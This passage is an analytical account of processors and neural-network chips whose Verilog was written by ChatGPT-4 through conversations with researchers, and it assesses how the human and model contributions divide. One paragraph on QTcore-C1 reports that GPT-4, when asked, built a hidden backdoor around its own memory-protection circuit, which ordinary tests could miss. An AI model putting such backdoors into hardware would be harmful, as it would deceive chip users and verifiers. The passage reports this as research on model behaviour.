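| 00 | PC + 1 | Fetching an instruction, and branching forward |
| 01 | The accumulator | Jumping, and calling a subroutine |
| 10 | PC − 3 | Branching back |

The specification at that stage required branches to move two places forward or back. The processor adds one to the program counter when it fetches an instruction, before executing it, so a forward branch has to add only one more and a backward branch has to subtract three. The model accounted for this in both cases.

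The same answer was still missing some inputs and outputs, which Pearce and the model added in later messages. For example, the printed code has no connections for the scan chain and no input that indicates whether the accumulator is zero, although all four branch instructions depend on that. So Pearce stopped when he had an answer he could work with, rather than holding out for a perfect one.

The scripted experiment counted a design as a failure if it still missed its specification after five regenerations, so a message like this one would have ended the run. In AutoChip's later version, a program chose between candidates by running them against a testbench. Pearce could not do that because most of the processor did not exist yet, so he had to choose by reading the code, which required knowing what a control unit needs.

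Pearce told Hertz that he was "not a chip design expert at all" and that this was the first chip he had designed, but the paper describes him as an experienced hardware design engineer. Both can be true, since he had been publishing research on models that write Verilog since 2020 but had not taken a chip to manufacture. His case is some evidence that a newcomer to tapeout can complete one with a model's help, but weak evidence about somebody who cannot read Verilog, because that person could not have told the eleventh answer from the first.

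Restarting makes the human contribution look smaller in every count. Pearce rejected ten control unit answers without typing anything, so those decisions add nothing to his 29%. He also went back several times to an earlier point in a conversation when he noticed a mistake only some messages later. If the logs keep only the version he continued with, the 125 messages also leave out those he typed between the mistake and the restart.

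### The Verilog and the wrapper

Although Pearce made this selection, ChatGPT-4 wrote the Verilog for the registers, the memory, the ALU, the control unit and the datapath that connects them. When a module needed changing, Pearce asked the model to revise it instead of editing the code himself. The only Verilog file he wrote was the wrapper for Tiny Tapeout, so "wholly-AI-written HDL" is accurate for the processor but not for every Verilog file that went into the layout.

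Luca Collini and ChatGPT divided the work similarly on his variant of the processor. Collini had the idea of adding a lock, so that the circuit works properly only with the right 16-bit key, and the model turned it into Verilog. For one module, he gave ChatGPT the original code, the key and a description of a new locking technique. Collini and Pearce report that the first answer had the correct structure, but the model made mistakes in combining the key with the constants in the code and needed more messages to get those values right.

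Pearce could set the size of the memory from the wrapper, and size was the processor's tightest constraint. Otherwise, the wrapper was much as Blocklove and colleagues describe it, wiring that had nothing to do with the processor itself. The design could address 32 bytes, but the manufactured version has 17, plus a fixed table of ten bytes for the digit patterns. One of the 17 serves the button and the display, so a program and its data had to fit into the other 16. Even with so little memory, QTcore-A1 filled 59.95% of its area, the highest figure of any design on the chip according to Tiny Tapeout.

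## QTcore-A1: who tested the processor and found its bugs

ChatGPT-4 wrote the processor's Verilog, but Pearce was responsible for checking it. He did the syntax checks, wrote the testbenches and decided what to tell the model when something failed. Blocklove and colleagues divided the work this way because some designs for the eight small circuits had passed the model's own tests without meeting their specifications. In *QTCore-A1*, the processor's page on the Tiny Tapeout site, Pearce likewise says that he wrote the testbenches, then went back and forth with GPT-4 until it had fixed all the bugs.

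The processor is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT-4 could write testbenches, since the model was never given that task here. That evidence comes mostly from the small circuits. The processor is better evidence about test programs, because the model did try to write those.

### Test programs

Testing a processor means writing programs for it to run, and people wrote the ones that tested QTcore-A1. Engineers write such programs in assembly language, in which each line stands for one instruction, and a tool called an assembler turns the lines into bytes. ChatGPT-4 wrote QTcore-A1's assembler in Python, in three messages and four restarts, and Blocklove and colleagues report that it did so with relative ease. But it struggled to write programs for the processor and produced only trivial ones.

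Pearce gives an example that switches some lights on or off each time the user presses a button:

```
 0: LDA 17     load the button and the lights
 1: AND 16     keep only the button's bit
 2: BNE_BWD    if it is 1, go back to 0
 3: LDA 17     load them again
 4: AND 16     keep only the button's bit
 5: BEQ_BWD    if it is 0, go back to 3
 6: LDA 14     load the counter
 7: XOR 16     change it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0
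 8: STA 14     store it
 9: ADDI 14    turn it into an address, 14 or 15
10: LDAR       load the pattern at that address
11: STA 17     send the pattern to the lights
12: CLR        set the accumulator to 0
13: JMP        jump to address 0
14: DATA 0     the counter, and also the pattern for "off"
15: DATA 24    the pattern for "on"
16: DATA 1     the position of the button's bit
```

The first three lines wait until nobody is pressing the button, and the next three wait for a press. A backward branch on this processor always goes back two places, so each of these loops has exactly three instructions. Address 14 holds the counter. When the counter is 0, line 10 reads that address and uses the 0 as the pattern for "off". This saves a byte, which the program needed because it fills the whole memory. Pearce almost certainly wrote the program, since ChatGPT-4 wrote nothing this complicated for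 the processor.

Blocklove and colleagues consider writing testbenches and other verification code the major limitation of the models they tried, and they believe the cause is a shortage of suitable open-source training data. That is plausible for testbenches, since people often publish a circuit without its tests. For the test programs, there were no examples at all, because QTcore-A1's instruction set was new. An assembler, by contrast, is mostly a lookup table, and there are plenty of examples in Python. Pearce wanted a new instruction set so that the model could not copy an existing processor, but this probably also made it harder for the model to write test programs. A program like the one above also requires keeping track of exact addresses, which may be difficult for a model however many examples it has seen. The team did not report trying ChatGPT-4 on programs for a familiar processor,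 which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

The model still played a part in the testing, because the human-written programs went through its assembler. A wrong byte from the assembler could have looked like a fault in the processor. In the example above, at least, all 17 bytes that Pearce lists match the instruction set. The assembler also produces two files for simulation. One writes the program directly into the simulated memory, and the other loads it through the scan chain, as a user of the real chip would have to.

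### A register one bit wide

ChatGPT-4 had written a shift register module with a parameter called `WIDTH`, which sets the number of bits. When the scan chain is on, this line moves the bits along:

```verilog
internal_data <= {internal_data[WIDTH-2:0], scan_in};
```

With a width of 8, the line keeps bits 6 to 0 and adds the incoming bit on the right. It refers to bits −1 to 0 when the width is 1, but bit −1 does not exist.

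The basic processor would not have exposed this fault, because its registers are three, five or eight bits wide. The topic just before the repair added an input/output byte, with seven bits for the lights and one for the button. Pearce may well have needed a one-bit register for the button, although Blocklove and colleagues do not explain how the fault came up.

Pearce pasted in the module, told ChatGPT-4 that "it doesn't work if the WIDTH is set to 1", and asked for a fix. The model traced the problem to the line above and replaced it with an `if` statement that has two branches. When `WIDTH` is 1, the first branch simply stores the incoming bit. For any other width, the second branch runs the original line unchanged.

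The logic is right, because a one-bit register has nothing to shift and the incoming bit replaces the old one. The repair may not have been enough for every tool, however. The second branch still contains the faulty expression, and Verilog tools generally examine both branches of an `if` like this one, even when one can never run. A `generate` block would have been safer because it removes the unused branch first. The topic had two messages and the paper prints only one, so there may have been another round.

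Pearce and ChatGPT-4 both deserve some credit for the diagnosis. Pearce had narrowed the failure down to a single value of one parameter, which is often the slow part of debugging, though he did not identify the faulty line or the cause. ChatGPT-4 worked out why that value caused the failure.

### A branch one place too short

The second repair concerned the specification. A forward branch originally moved two places, and the team found out by running programs in simulation that this was too short to be useful. The processor's jump instruction takes its destination from the accumulator, so a program needs one instruction to load the destination and another to jump. To make a jump conditional, the program has to be able to skip both:

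```
4: BEQ_FWD    if the accumulator is 0, go to 7
5: LDA 15     otherwise load the destination
6: JMP        and jump there
7: ...        the program continues here
```

This works with a branch of three places. A branch of two would have landed on line 6, the jump itself, with the accumulator still at 0. The processor would then have jumped to address 0 and restarted the program. (Pearce counts the instructions skipped, so he describes the longer branch as "2 instructions forward".)

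Verilog that followed the original specification perfectly would have had the same problem, and no compiler would have reported an error. Someone had to try writing a realistic program to discover that it did not fit. ChatGPT-4 wrote no such programs, so it had little chance of noticing the problem.

Changing one number took five messages and three restarts across the specification, the control unit and the datapath. The likely reason is that fetching an instruction and branching forward shared the "PC + 1" setting in the control signals from topic 04. Under the new rule, the branch had to add two after the fetch, so it needed its own setting, which the datapath had to provide and the control unit had to select.

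Pearce's message about the specification was 1,275 characters long, and the answer he kept was 1,635. The lengths are similar, so he probably pasted in the relevant part of the specification and got back a revised version. The model then wrote the new Verilog.

### Faults in the control unit and datapath

Most of the bug fixing happened in two other topics, "Control unit bug fixing" (topic 13) and "Datapath bug fixing and updates" (topic 16), with six messages each. Blocklove and colleagues print no messages from either, but they report that Pearce's messages in topic 13 averaged 32 lines, so he must have been pasting in code, simulator output or both. ChatGPT-4 deserves credit for finding the causes if he mostly sent the simulator's output, but if he explained what the control unit was doing wrong, he had already found them himself. The annotated chats in *Data Repository for Chip-Chat*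 can show which he did.

The six jobs came out as follows:

| Job | One-bit register | Branch distance | Topics 13 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | The team required the scan chain; Pearce needed a width of 1 | Pearce and ChatGPT-4 for the old rule; the team for the new one | Pearce and ChatGPT-4 |
| Writing | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-4 |
| Detecting | Pearce | The team, by running programs in simulation | Pearce, with his testbenches |
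| Diagnosing | Pearce found the condition, ChatGPT-4 the cause | The team | Depends on what Pearce's messages contained |
| Repairing | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-4, to the new rule | ChatGPT-4 |
| Accepting | Pearce | Pearce | Pearce |

In the table, ChatGPT-4 does all the writing and repairing, and people do all the detecting and accepting. Who made the diagnosis varies by topic and is still unresolved for the two largest.

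### Nineteen messages

Blocklove and colleagues write that ChatGPT-4 generally produced code of relatively high quality, "as can be seen by the short verification turnaround". Their evidence is that the bug-fixing topics used just 19 of the 125 messages once the assembler was ready. The sum is correct:

| Topic | Messages | Restarts | Pearce's characters | Model's characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
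| 10 to 12: branch update | 5 | 3 | 5,906 | 6,330 |
| 13: control unit | 6 | 1 | 5,413 | 8,001 |
| 15: shift register | 2 | 0 | 985 | 2,593 |
| 16: datapath | 6 | 0 | 2,979 | 4,613 |
| Total | 19 | 4 | 15,283 | 21,537 |

The figure of 19 is too high as a count of bugs in the model's code. The five messages on the branch update changed the specification, and topic 16 mixed updates with bug fixes. That leaves between 8 and 14 messages about faults in the Verilog.

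The total number of corrections is higher than 19, because that count starts after the assembler and leaves out everything Pearce caught by reading the code. For example, the control unit's first module definition lacked several inputs and outputs, and the messages that added them came before the count starts. 61 of the 65 restarts also came before it, and each discarded an answer that Pearce did not want. Some of those answers probably contained bugs that would otherwise have turned up in simulation.

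The number is also a poor measure of how quickly the verification went. At the paper's average of 30 seconds each, ChatGPT-4 took less than 12 minutes to generate the 23 answers in the bug-fixing topics, including restarts. But before each exchange, Pearce had to write a test, run it, work out whether the processor, the test or the assembler was at fault, and decide how to describe the problem. He could do all of this outside the chat, and the paper doesn't report how many hours it took. The list of repair messages could be short because the Verilog was good, because Pearce described the faults well, or because the tests didn't find very many.

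The claim still has some merit. The shift register took two messages and the control unit six, which is few for a processor with 24 instructions, especially since the model that wrote it could not run its own code. The scripted experiment sometimes needed 20 messages for a single small circuit and its testbench, but there the model also had to repair the tests, which Pearce wrote for the processor.

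Pearce wrote 41.5% of the text in these topics, compared with 29% of the whole conversation. His messages averaged 804 characters, up from 641 in the other topics, while the model's answers averaged 1,134, down from 1,733. These differences don't necessarily mean that Pearce did more of the thinking in the chat. He usually had to paste in a faulty module to get it repaired, as he did with the shift register, and the answers were shorter partly because a repair needs less explanation than a new component. His largest contribution to the bug fixing was the testing, which adds hardly any characters to the count.

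### Making the processor fit

Pearce also had to fit the processor into its small area, and he did some of that work outside the chat too. To find a memory size that fits, a designer generally sets a number in the wrapper, runs the layout tools and checks the result, without needing the model. Blocklove and colleagues do not report how many sizes Pearce tried before settling on 17 bytes instead of 32.

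The memory was the obvious thing to cut. Each bit is stored in a circuit called a flip-flop, and the finished processor has 168 flip-flops. The control unit's state, the program counter, the instruction register and the accumulator use 24. The other 144 are enough for 18 bytes of memory.

That total also resolves a discrepancy between descriptions of the chip's memory. Blocklove and colleagues count the input/output byte as one of the 17, which would leave 16 for a program and its data. Pearce's memory map has 17 ordinary bytes, at addresses 0 to 16, and a separate input/output byte at address 17. The 168 flip-flops match Pearce's map, and the button program uses all 17 ordinary bytes, so programs had one more byte available than the paper suggests. In *QTcore-C1*, which describes the larger processor that followed, Pearce recalls a design with less than 20 bytes of memory and "basically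 no peripherals".

ChatGPT-4 helped with the size in at least one place, if "ALU optimisation", the last topic in the conversation, was about saving area. Pearce's message on that topic was 98 characters long, and ChatGPT-4's reply was 32 lines.

### What the tests covered

The team tested all 24 instructions in simulation and on an FPGA, using assembly programs that Blocklove and colleagues call comprehensive. The button program alone uses ten of the instructions. The FPGA test shows that software can turn the Verilog into a circuit that works with real buttons and lights. It is less useful for finding misunderstandings, because the FPGA runs the same Verilog as the simulator and the same person decides what counts as a correct result.

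Working out the right results was harder than it would have been for a standard processor. A team building a RISC-V processor can compare it with Spike, a reference model, but a new instruction set has no such model unless somebody writes one, and the paper does not mention one. Pearce had to rely on a specification that he and ChatGPT-4 had written together. Testing every instruction is also a much weaker check than testing every situation. The add instruction alone has 65,536 possible pairs of numbers, and a fault might appear only when one particular instruction follows another.

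The reported tests checked whether the processor worked and did not cover security. The paper mentions six types of hardware bug, but these come from an earlier study in which Pearce and others looked for weaknesses in Verilog written by GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. Blocklove and colleagues report no similar check on QTcore-A1.

They also do not report testing the manufactured chip. Tiny Tapeout expected the chips in October 2023 and the circuit boards in December, months after the first version of the paper came out. Pearce gives detailed instructions for loading and running a program on the chip, but no results from running one on the manufactured chip.

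Some of the publicity prematurely described the chip as manufactured. In June 2023 Hertz wrote that the researchers had used ChatGPT to "design and physically manufacture" a microprocessor, although the same article later said the design had been sent for fabrication. New York University's announcement of the study by Blocklove and colleagues also described the researchers as fabricating a chip in its first sentence, then as sending the designs to be manufactured in the next paragraph. NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, later announced a finished chip designed through conversations with GPT-4, but this was a different chip, QTcore-C1.

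## QTcore-C1: a contest winner that reached silicon

In spring 2023 Efabless, the company behind the shared production runs, invited people to design an open-source chip with generative AI in three weeks and offered to manufacture the best designs for free. Pearce entered QTcore-C1, a larger relative of QTcore-A1. To run the contest, Efabless had to specify what it would accept as an AI-generated design and what evidence it wanted.

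### What entrants had to prove

Efabless's *Join the AI Generated Open-Source Silicon Design Challenge* required that AI write each design's Verilog and that entrants publish all their prompts or session logs. Entrants also had to supply testbenches, which they could write by hand. Every design had to fit into Caravel, Efabless's standard frame for customers' circuits, and pass the company's checks before tapeout. Winners had to provide a video and screenshots showing how they had made their designs.

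The rules reserved only two of the six jobs, writing and repairing, for the AI. An entrant could have set the whole specification, diagnosed every fault and dictated each correction, and the design would still have qualified. The rules also accepted less evidence than a full chat log, and prompts alone do not show what the model answered or how many answers the entrant discarded.

The judges considered each project's documentation, prompts, code, test coverage and technical merit, along with a poll of community interest. No criterion explicitly rewarded entrants for giving the model less help. Six designs met all the requirements, according to Nenni (2023) in *Efabless Celebrates AI Design Challenge Winners!*, and the choice of three winners was very close. QTcore-C1 came first "by the slimmest of margins" (Efabless, 2023), and each winner received chips and boards worth $9,750. One of the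 five judges was the chief executive of Rapid Silicon, whose employees took third place. The rules barred Efabless's staff from entering, but not the judges' staff.

Efabless also announced that none of the winners had ever used OpenLane. This is true of Pearce only in that he had not run it himself. Tiny Tapeout's scripts had used it to build QTcore-A1's layout a few weeks earlier.

### Cyberrio and the other winners

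Second place went to Cyberrio, a RISC-V processor by Xinze Wang, Guohua Yin and Yifei Zhu of the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute. Efabless said the processor's Verilog was produced through a series of prompts to ChatGPT-4. The team had to publish those prompts. The winners' page links to the project's code repository but quotes none of the prompts.

Tan (2024) describes Cyberrio as a project of the RIOS laboratory and goes further, crediting GPT-4 with a part in everything from the initial specification to functional verification. The abstract contains no prompts or message counts to support this. RISC-V already defines what each instruction does, so in the specification GPT-4 could have helped define only how this processor would carry the instructions out.

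Pearce's objection to RISC-V, that GPT-4 might have seen similar processors in training, also applies to Cyberrio. A RISC-V entry is therefore weaker evidence that the language model can design something new, though a reference model such as Spike makes it easier to show that the processor is correct.

Efabless also published an interview with an unnamed designer, who may or may not have worked on Cyberrio. This designer set up a validation environment first, then had GPT-4 write one module at a time. When a module failed, the designer began with simple prompts and made them more complex until the tests ran. GPT-4 needed exhaustive instructions for circuits that do several things at once or must signal each other that data is ready. Its code often had syntax and logic errors that required manual inspection. If the designer was describing Cyberrio, a person did much of the verification, although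 GPT-4 could still have written some of the tests.

Efabless ran a second contest that summer, with Pearce now among the judges, and a third under the same requirement to publish prompts. The winners of the first two, as Efabless' *Celebrating Innovation and Excellence* and the earlier announcements describe them, gave the model very different starting points:

| Contest and place | Design | What the model started from | Who wrote the tests |
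|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1st | QTcore-C1 | Pearce's requirements for a new processor | Pearce |
| First, 2nd | Cyberrio | The RISC-V instruction set | GPT-4 had a part, according to Tan |
| First, 3rd | A controller that predicts a system's behaviour | MATLAB code for the controller | Not stated |
| Second, 1st | A neural network that recognises handwritten digits | A Python version in TensorFlow, a machine-learning package | Not stated |
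| Second, 2nd | A RISC-V extension for cryptography | The idea for the extension | GPT-4, plus automatically generated tests |
| Second, 3rd | A coprocessor for vector instructions | A person's plan of its internal structure | ChatGPT |

For the controller and the neural network, the model was partly translating a working program into hardware. Such a program already defines many of the details that a specification has to cover, so fewer design decisions were left to the model than with Pearce's processor.

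The vector coprocessor shows how a complete set of prompts can still mislead. According to its project page on Efabless' platform, ChatGPT wrote all the code, including the test cases but not the file paths, guided by a person who already knew what the internal structure would look like. When the team found a bug, it went back to an earlier prompt and fixed the code there, so the published prompts may be out of order. A reader could see requests leading smoothly to working code, with little sign of the failures in between, so counting the prompts would underestimate the human work on debugging.

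### From 17 bytes of memory to 256

For QTcore-C1, Pearce asked for 256 bytes of memory, a timer, input and output ports, memory protection and more flexible branches. The processor was meant to assist the one already in Caravel, so it also needed a way to exchange signals with that processor and interrupt it. Pearce told Efabless that the goal was to do this "without writing a single line of Verilog". Pearce nearly met that goal, reporting that GPT-4 wrote all the functional Verilog except the top-level wrapper. Efabless's blog slightly overstated GPT-4's role by crediting it with "every component and every signal". Tom's Hardware quoted that line but noted that ChatGPT had not designed the whole processor.

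The larger memory needed eight-bit addresses, from 0 to 255, but every instruction still had to fit into one byte. The instruction therefore holds four bits of the address, and a new segment register holds the other four. This divides the memory into 16 segments of 16 bytes. If a program sets this register to 15, `LDA 0` loads the byte at address 15 × 16 + 0, or 240.

Branches gained a direction bit and a three-bit distance, so a program can move up to seven places forward or backward. The 27 instructions in the new set use 236 of the 256 possible byte values and leave 20 undefined.

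The list of features came from Pearce, who says that GPT-4 helped design the instruction set. Segments are an old way of reaching more memory with short addresses, used in Intel's 8086, so either Pearce or GPT-4 could have suggested them. Pearce published all the conversation logs with the project, so readers can check the logs for who proposed the idea.

Pearce added the memory protection for a reason that had little to do with what a small processor needs: he mainly wanted to see whether GPT-4 would knowingly build a backdoor, a hidden way around it. GPT-4 built one when asked, in the conversation Pearce labels C18. He takes this as a sign that the model in some sense understood security. At the least, it means that the model could write a circuit that defeated its own specification, and ordinary tests of the intended behaviour might well miss it.

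### Tests that took 45 minutes

Pearce and GPT-4 divided the testing as they had for QTcore-A1, with Pearce writing the testbenches and GPT-4 the assembler. This time even the shortest simulation took more than 45 minutes, so a repair that GPT-4 wrote in under a minute could take most of an hour to check.

The simulations revealed several bugs. GPT-4 sometimes found the cause after Pearce had told it only that something was going wrong. At other times he had to specify the change, such as a different variable type or a new value for a constant, which would have counted as advanced human feedback in the scripted experiment. Large files were especially difficult. Pearce does not say how often each kind of feedback was needed.

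In NYU Tandon's *From "Chip Chat" to "Chip In Hand"*, Siddharth Garg, one of the Chip-Chat researchers, suggests that a biologist with no expertise in chip design could turn an idea into silicon this way. But with the GPT-4 of 2023, that biologist would sometimes have had to know which constant in the Verilog was wrong.

One of the test programs, which Pearce prints in the project's documentation, exercises the ports, the timer and the memory protection. Its first part allows code to run only in segments 0 to 3 and 8 to 11. It ends like this:

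```
 22: LUI 3     set the accumulator to 3 × 16 = 48
 23: JMP       jump to address 48
 48: CLR       set the accumulator to 0
 49: LUI 15    set it to 15 × 16 = 240
 50: ADDI 1    add 1, which makes 241
 51: STA 15    store 241 at address 255
 52: JMP       jump to address 241
241: CLR       the processor should halt here
242: JMP       otherwise, jump back to address 0
```

Address 241 is in segment 15, where code may not run, so a correct processor halts. If the protection failed, the last two lines would send the program back to the beginning and it would never stop, which makes the fault easy to notice. After the halt, the test requires particular values in the output port and four bytes of memory.

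One of those values depends on a detail that the specification leaves open. The program checks that the timer reads 2, which is right if the timer advances once per instruction. But each instruction takes two clock cycles, and the description of the timer does not give its speed. Pearce may have decided the speed beforehand, or he may have seen the result in a simulation and written the test to match, much as ChatGPT-4 did with the shift register. In the second case, the test would detect a later change in the timer but not an original mistake.

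The program uses ten of the 27 instructions and none of the new branches, so other tests had to cover the rest. The documentation lists two testbenches for the full design and one that works through the scan chain.

### What happened on the real chip

The manufactured QTcore-C1 chip worked well enough to run a Christmas light show, which was more than anyone had reported for QTcore-A1. Getting it to run the show exposed three problems that the simulations had missed.

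The first was in the test program, which had passed only because the simulator inspected values inside the design. A simulator can display any register or byte of memory, whereas a person with a real chip sees only what reaches the pins or what another processor reads out. In the printed program, for example, four of the six checks read bytes in memory. Those checks are reasonable tests of the processor's logic, but they do not show that a result can get out of the chip.

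A configuration step was also missing. Both faults were in the test set-up, which was Pearce's responsibility. Correcting them did not require changing GPT-4's Verilog, which was impossible by then because the chip had already been made.

The third problem is harder to assign. The chip did not always restart after a halt instruction. According to the specification, `HLT` stops the processor until a reset, so a chip that stayed halted without one would be doing what Pearce and GPT-4 had agreed. If it stayed halted after a proper reset, something was wrong, and there are several places where the fault could be:

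- **The software that operated the chip.** Caravel's own processor reads and writes all of QTcore-C1's registers through the scan chain. One of them holds the control unit's state in three bits, of which exactly one should be on. If loading a program also overwrote those bits, a wrong value could have left the processor halted or in a state that does not exist.
- **The wrapper.** Pearce wrote the module that connects the processor to Caravel, and a mistake there could have kept a reset from arriving properly.
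- **The control unit.** GPT-4 wrote the logic that should take the processor out of the halted state, and it may have missed a case.
- **The layout.** A signal that arrived slightly too late could have caused a failure on the chip even though the Verilog was correct.

A simulation of the same Verilog with the same inputs and starting values gives the same result every time. Because the fault came and went, something probably differed between the attempts on the chip, perhaps the timing of the reset or a value left over in a register. This is a clue, but it doesn't settle the cause, since either difference would be compatible with most of these explanations.

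Repeating the exact sequence in simulation would narrow down the possible causes. If the simulated processor also stayed halted, the cause would be in the Verilog or in the commands sent to it, and the waveforms would show which. If it restarted every time, the layout or the equipment around the chip would be a more likely cause. If the control unit is at fault, GPT-4 wrote the bug and Pearce's tests missed it. The printed test program ends at the halt and never tries to restart the processor.

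## Two spiking neural network chips from Johns Hopkins

Tomlinson, Li and Andreou (2024), at Johns Hopkins University, used ChatGPT-4 to design a chip that they submitted to Tiny Tapeout in autumn 2023. *Designing Silicon Brains using LLM* describes the help ChatGPT-4 needed in more detail than Pearce does. It prints ChatGPT-4's first attempts at the main modules, numbers the faults in them, and often gives the number of further prompts each repair took. The team calls the chip "one of the first ASICs synthesized entirely from natural conversational language" (an ASIC is a chip made for one particular job), and concludes that somebody who did not know Verilog would find it hard to work this way.

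In April 2024 the same laboratory submitted a second, larger chip, for which ChatGPT-4 wrote the testbenches as well.

### The neuron

Both chips contain a small spiking neural network, in which the neurons send each other brief pulses, or spikes. The team chose one of the simplest types, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up its input, loses a little of the total at every clock tick, and spikes when the total passes a threshold. Engineers call the running total the membrane potential, after the voltage across the membrane of a nerve cell. Slightly simplified, the equations are:

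```
V[t] = max(V[t-1] + I[t] - leak, 0)    if the neuron does not spike
V[t] = 0                               if the neuron spikes

The neuron spikes when V[t] > threshold.
```

V is the potential and I is the input. With a threshold of 100, a leak of 5 and a steady input of 40, the potential rises from 0 to 35, 70 and then 105, so the neuron spikes on the third tick and resets to 0. It then ignores its input for a fixed number of ticks, called the refractory period.

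The team's first message, which was 24 words long and contained no equations, asked for a Verilog module for a neuron of this type, with a multibit input and a refractory period. ChatGPT-4 supplied the logic. The model had few circuits to copy from. Tomlinson and colleagues searched GitHub and found three Verilog repositories containing "integrate and fire", compared with 750 across all languages. But the team knew well what a correct neuron looked like, since Andreou had co-written a paper on digital spiking neurons in 2013.

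At a glance, the team writes, the answer looked very impressive. Reading it carefully and simulating it turned up four faults. Two were simple: ChatGPT-4 had not declared the spike output as a register, and it had set that output from two different places. Each took one more prompt. The other two were in the arithmetic:

```verilog
if (membrane_potential + current > THRESHOLD)
  // spike and reset
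else if (membrane_potential + current - LEAK_RATE < 8'd0)
  membrane_potential <= 8'd0;
```

All these values have eight bits, so the sum wraps round at 256, like the sum in the adder. The default threshold was 255, which an eight-bit sum can never exceed, so a neuron with the default settings could never have spiked. The second condition is meant to catch a potential that would fall below zero, but it could never be true because the values are unsigned.

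Repairing the arithmetic took several rounds, which Tomlinson and colleagues do not count. This is the version they accepted:

```verilog
if (membrane_potential < LEAK_RATE)
  membrane_potential <= current;
else if (membrane_potential + current < membrane_potential)
  membrane_potential <= THRESHOLD;
else
  membrane_potential <= membrane_potential + current - LEAK_RATE;
```

The second condition now makes good use of the wrapping, because a sum smaller than one of its parts must have wrapped. The first condition is a shortcut that doesn't match the team's equation. Suppose the leak is 50, the threshold is 30 and the input is a steady 40. By the equation, the potential stays at 0 and the neuron never spikes, but in the Verilog the potential jumps to 40 and the neuron spikes repeatedly. The team may have noticed this and decided it didn't matter, or its tests may never have combined a strong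 leak with a low threshold. Either way, people judged the neuron functional, so they get the credit or blame for accepting it.

Later changes went better. ChatGPT-4 made the threshold, leak and refractory period programmable without a mistake.

### Faults in the rest of the first chip

The team decided on two layers of three neurons. Each spike adds a programmable number, its weight, to the input of the neuron that receives it. ChatGPT-4 also had to write a serial interface for loading the weights and a top module to connect everything. Its first attempts contained many more errors, and the repairs needed very different amounts of help:

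| Fault | Who knew the remedy | Further prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven simple errors across the four modules, such as an undeclared name | Not stated | 1 each |
| Neuron: arithmetic that wraps | Not stated | Several |
| Network: weights passed through two-dimensional ports | The team | Not counted |
| Network: invalid code for creating the neurons | The team | 7 for the first layer's code |
| Serial interface: faulty control logic | Not stated | Not counted |
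| Synthesis: one loop variable used in two places | The team | Apparently 1, after long debugging |

The paper does not specify whether the team responded to the simple errors by naming the fix, pointing to the faulty line or only passing on an error message. Andreou JHU Lab has a public repository for each chip. According to the papers, these repositories contain the transcripts, which could show what the team did.

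Several of the faults arose only because the team wanted Verilog and ChatGPT-4 repeatedly used features of SystemVerilog, a later extension of the language. These features included the two-dimensional ports. ChatGPT-4 had written the nine weights between the layers as a three-by-three grid of eight-bit values, which Verilog does not allow on a port. Further prompting did not help until a team member suggested flattening the grid into one bundle of 72 wires. In the bundle, the weight in row 1, column 2 starts at bit (1 × 3 + 2) × 8, or 40. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that the person prompting had to know Verilog to suggest this, which limits the method to experienced engineers.

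ChatGPT-4 then had to unpack the bundle inside the module, and it wrote this:

```verilog
initial begin
  for (i = 0; i < 3; i = i + 1)
    for (j = 0; j < 3; j = j + 1)
      weights[i][j] = weights_flat[(i*3 + j)*8 +: 8];
end
```

The indexing is right, but an `initial` block runs only once, at the start. The network would have copied the values on the wires at that moment and ignored any weights a user loaded afterwards. Code like this can compile without errors or warnings, so finding the fault requires knowing that the weights are supposed to change. When the team asked for a correction, ChatGPT-4 introduced a new syntax error elsewhere in the module.

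The code that creates the neurons took seven further prompts to fix, the most of any repair for which the number of prompts is known. ChatGPT-4 had tried to create a whole layer in one statement, with syntax that Verilog does not accept. The team eventually told it to declare each neuron separately and then join them together. Along the way, ChatGPT-4 broke other parts of the code. In one place it replaced the word `begin` with an opening bracket, as in the programming language C, but kept the matching `end`.

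One wrong answer was due to the team's prompt, which asked for a register file "that stores all the parameters to our network" without saying which parameters. ChatGPT-4 gave every neuron its own threshold, leak and refractory period and left out the weights, but the team had wanted the weights and one shared set of the other values. Tomlinson and colleagues note that the model guessed instead of asking. Seeing the wrong answer helped the team work out part of its own specification, and one more message produced nearly the right module, with a small syntax error. ChatGPT-4 then merged the module into the network without a mistake.

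The serial interface follows a common standard called SPI, in which the sender puts one bit at a time on a data wire and marks each bit with a tick on a separate clock wire. ChatGPT-4 included the clock wire among the inputs but never used it, so its circuit took in a bit at every tick of the chip's own clock. If the chip's clock had been ten times faster than the sender's, the circuit would have filled all 16 places while the sender was still on the second bit. After a reset, the control logic could also start in whatever state it had been about to enter before the reset.

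Tomlinson and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of experience with Verilog and SPI. Their own search makes that explanation less convincing for SPI. It found 530 Verilog repositories mentioning "spi", far more than it found for the neuron, yet ChatGPT-4 understood the neuron's basic concept and got the most important part of the interface wrong. However, the search only counts repositories that contain a word. It doesn't measure the code's quality or show whether OpenAI trained on it.

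### A reused loop variable

The last fault appeared during synthesis, when Yosys rejected the design. The cause was in these two blocks, shortened here:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk or posedge reset)
  if (reset)
    for (idx1 = 0; idx1 < 3; idx1 = idx1 + 1)
      FIRST_LAYER_WEIGHTS[idx1] <= 8'd0;

always @(*)
  for (idx1 = 0; idx1 < 3; idx1 = idx1 + 1)
    input_currents[idx1] = spikes_in[idx1] ? FIRST_LAYER_WEIGHTS[idx1] : 8'd0;
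```

Both blocks use the same loop counter, `idx1`. This would look harmless to a programmer, because a loop counter normally has no effect after its loop ends. Yosys reported that two sources were driving the same wire, but the error message identified a flip-flop by an internal number and didn't mention `idx1` or a line of the code. Yosys had apparently built a register for the counter in the first block, and that register conflicted with the second block.

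The team needed extensive debugging to trace the error message to the variable. It then asked ChatGPT-4 for new loop variables, and the error disappeared. Judged by the number of prompts, this would be one of the easiest repairs on the chip. In terms of the six jobs, Yosys detected the fault, people diagnosed it and worked out the remedy, and ChatGPT-4 renamed the variables.

People also wrote the testbenches for the first chip. Tomlinson and colleagues describe the testbenches as handcrafted but do not report what the tests covered. The finished design filled 33% of a 320 by 200 micron area.

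### 117 iterations for 337 lines

The second chip has three layers of three neurons. Each neuron is now recurrent, meaning its spike feeds back into its own input at the next step. A user can load 39 bytes into the chip: 27 weights, plus each layer's threshold, decay rate, refractory period and feedback strength.

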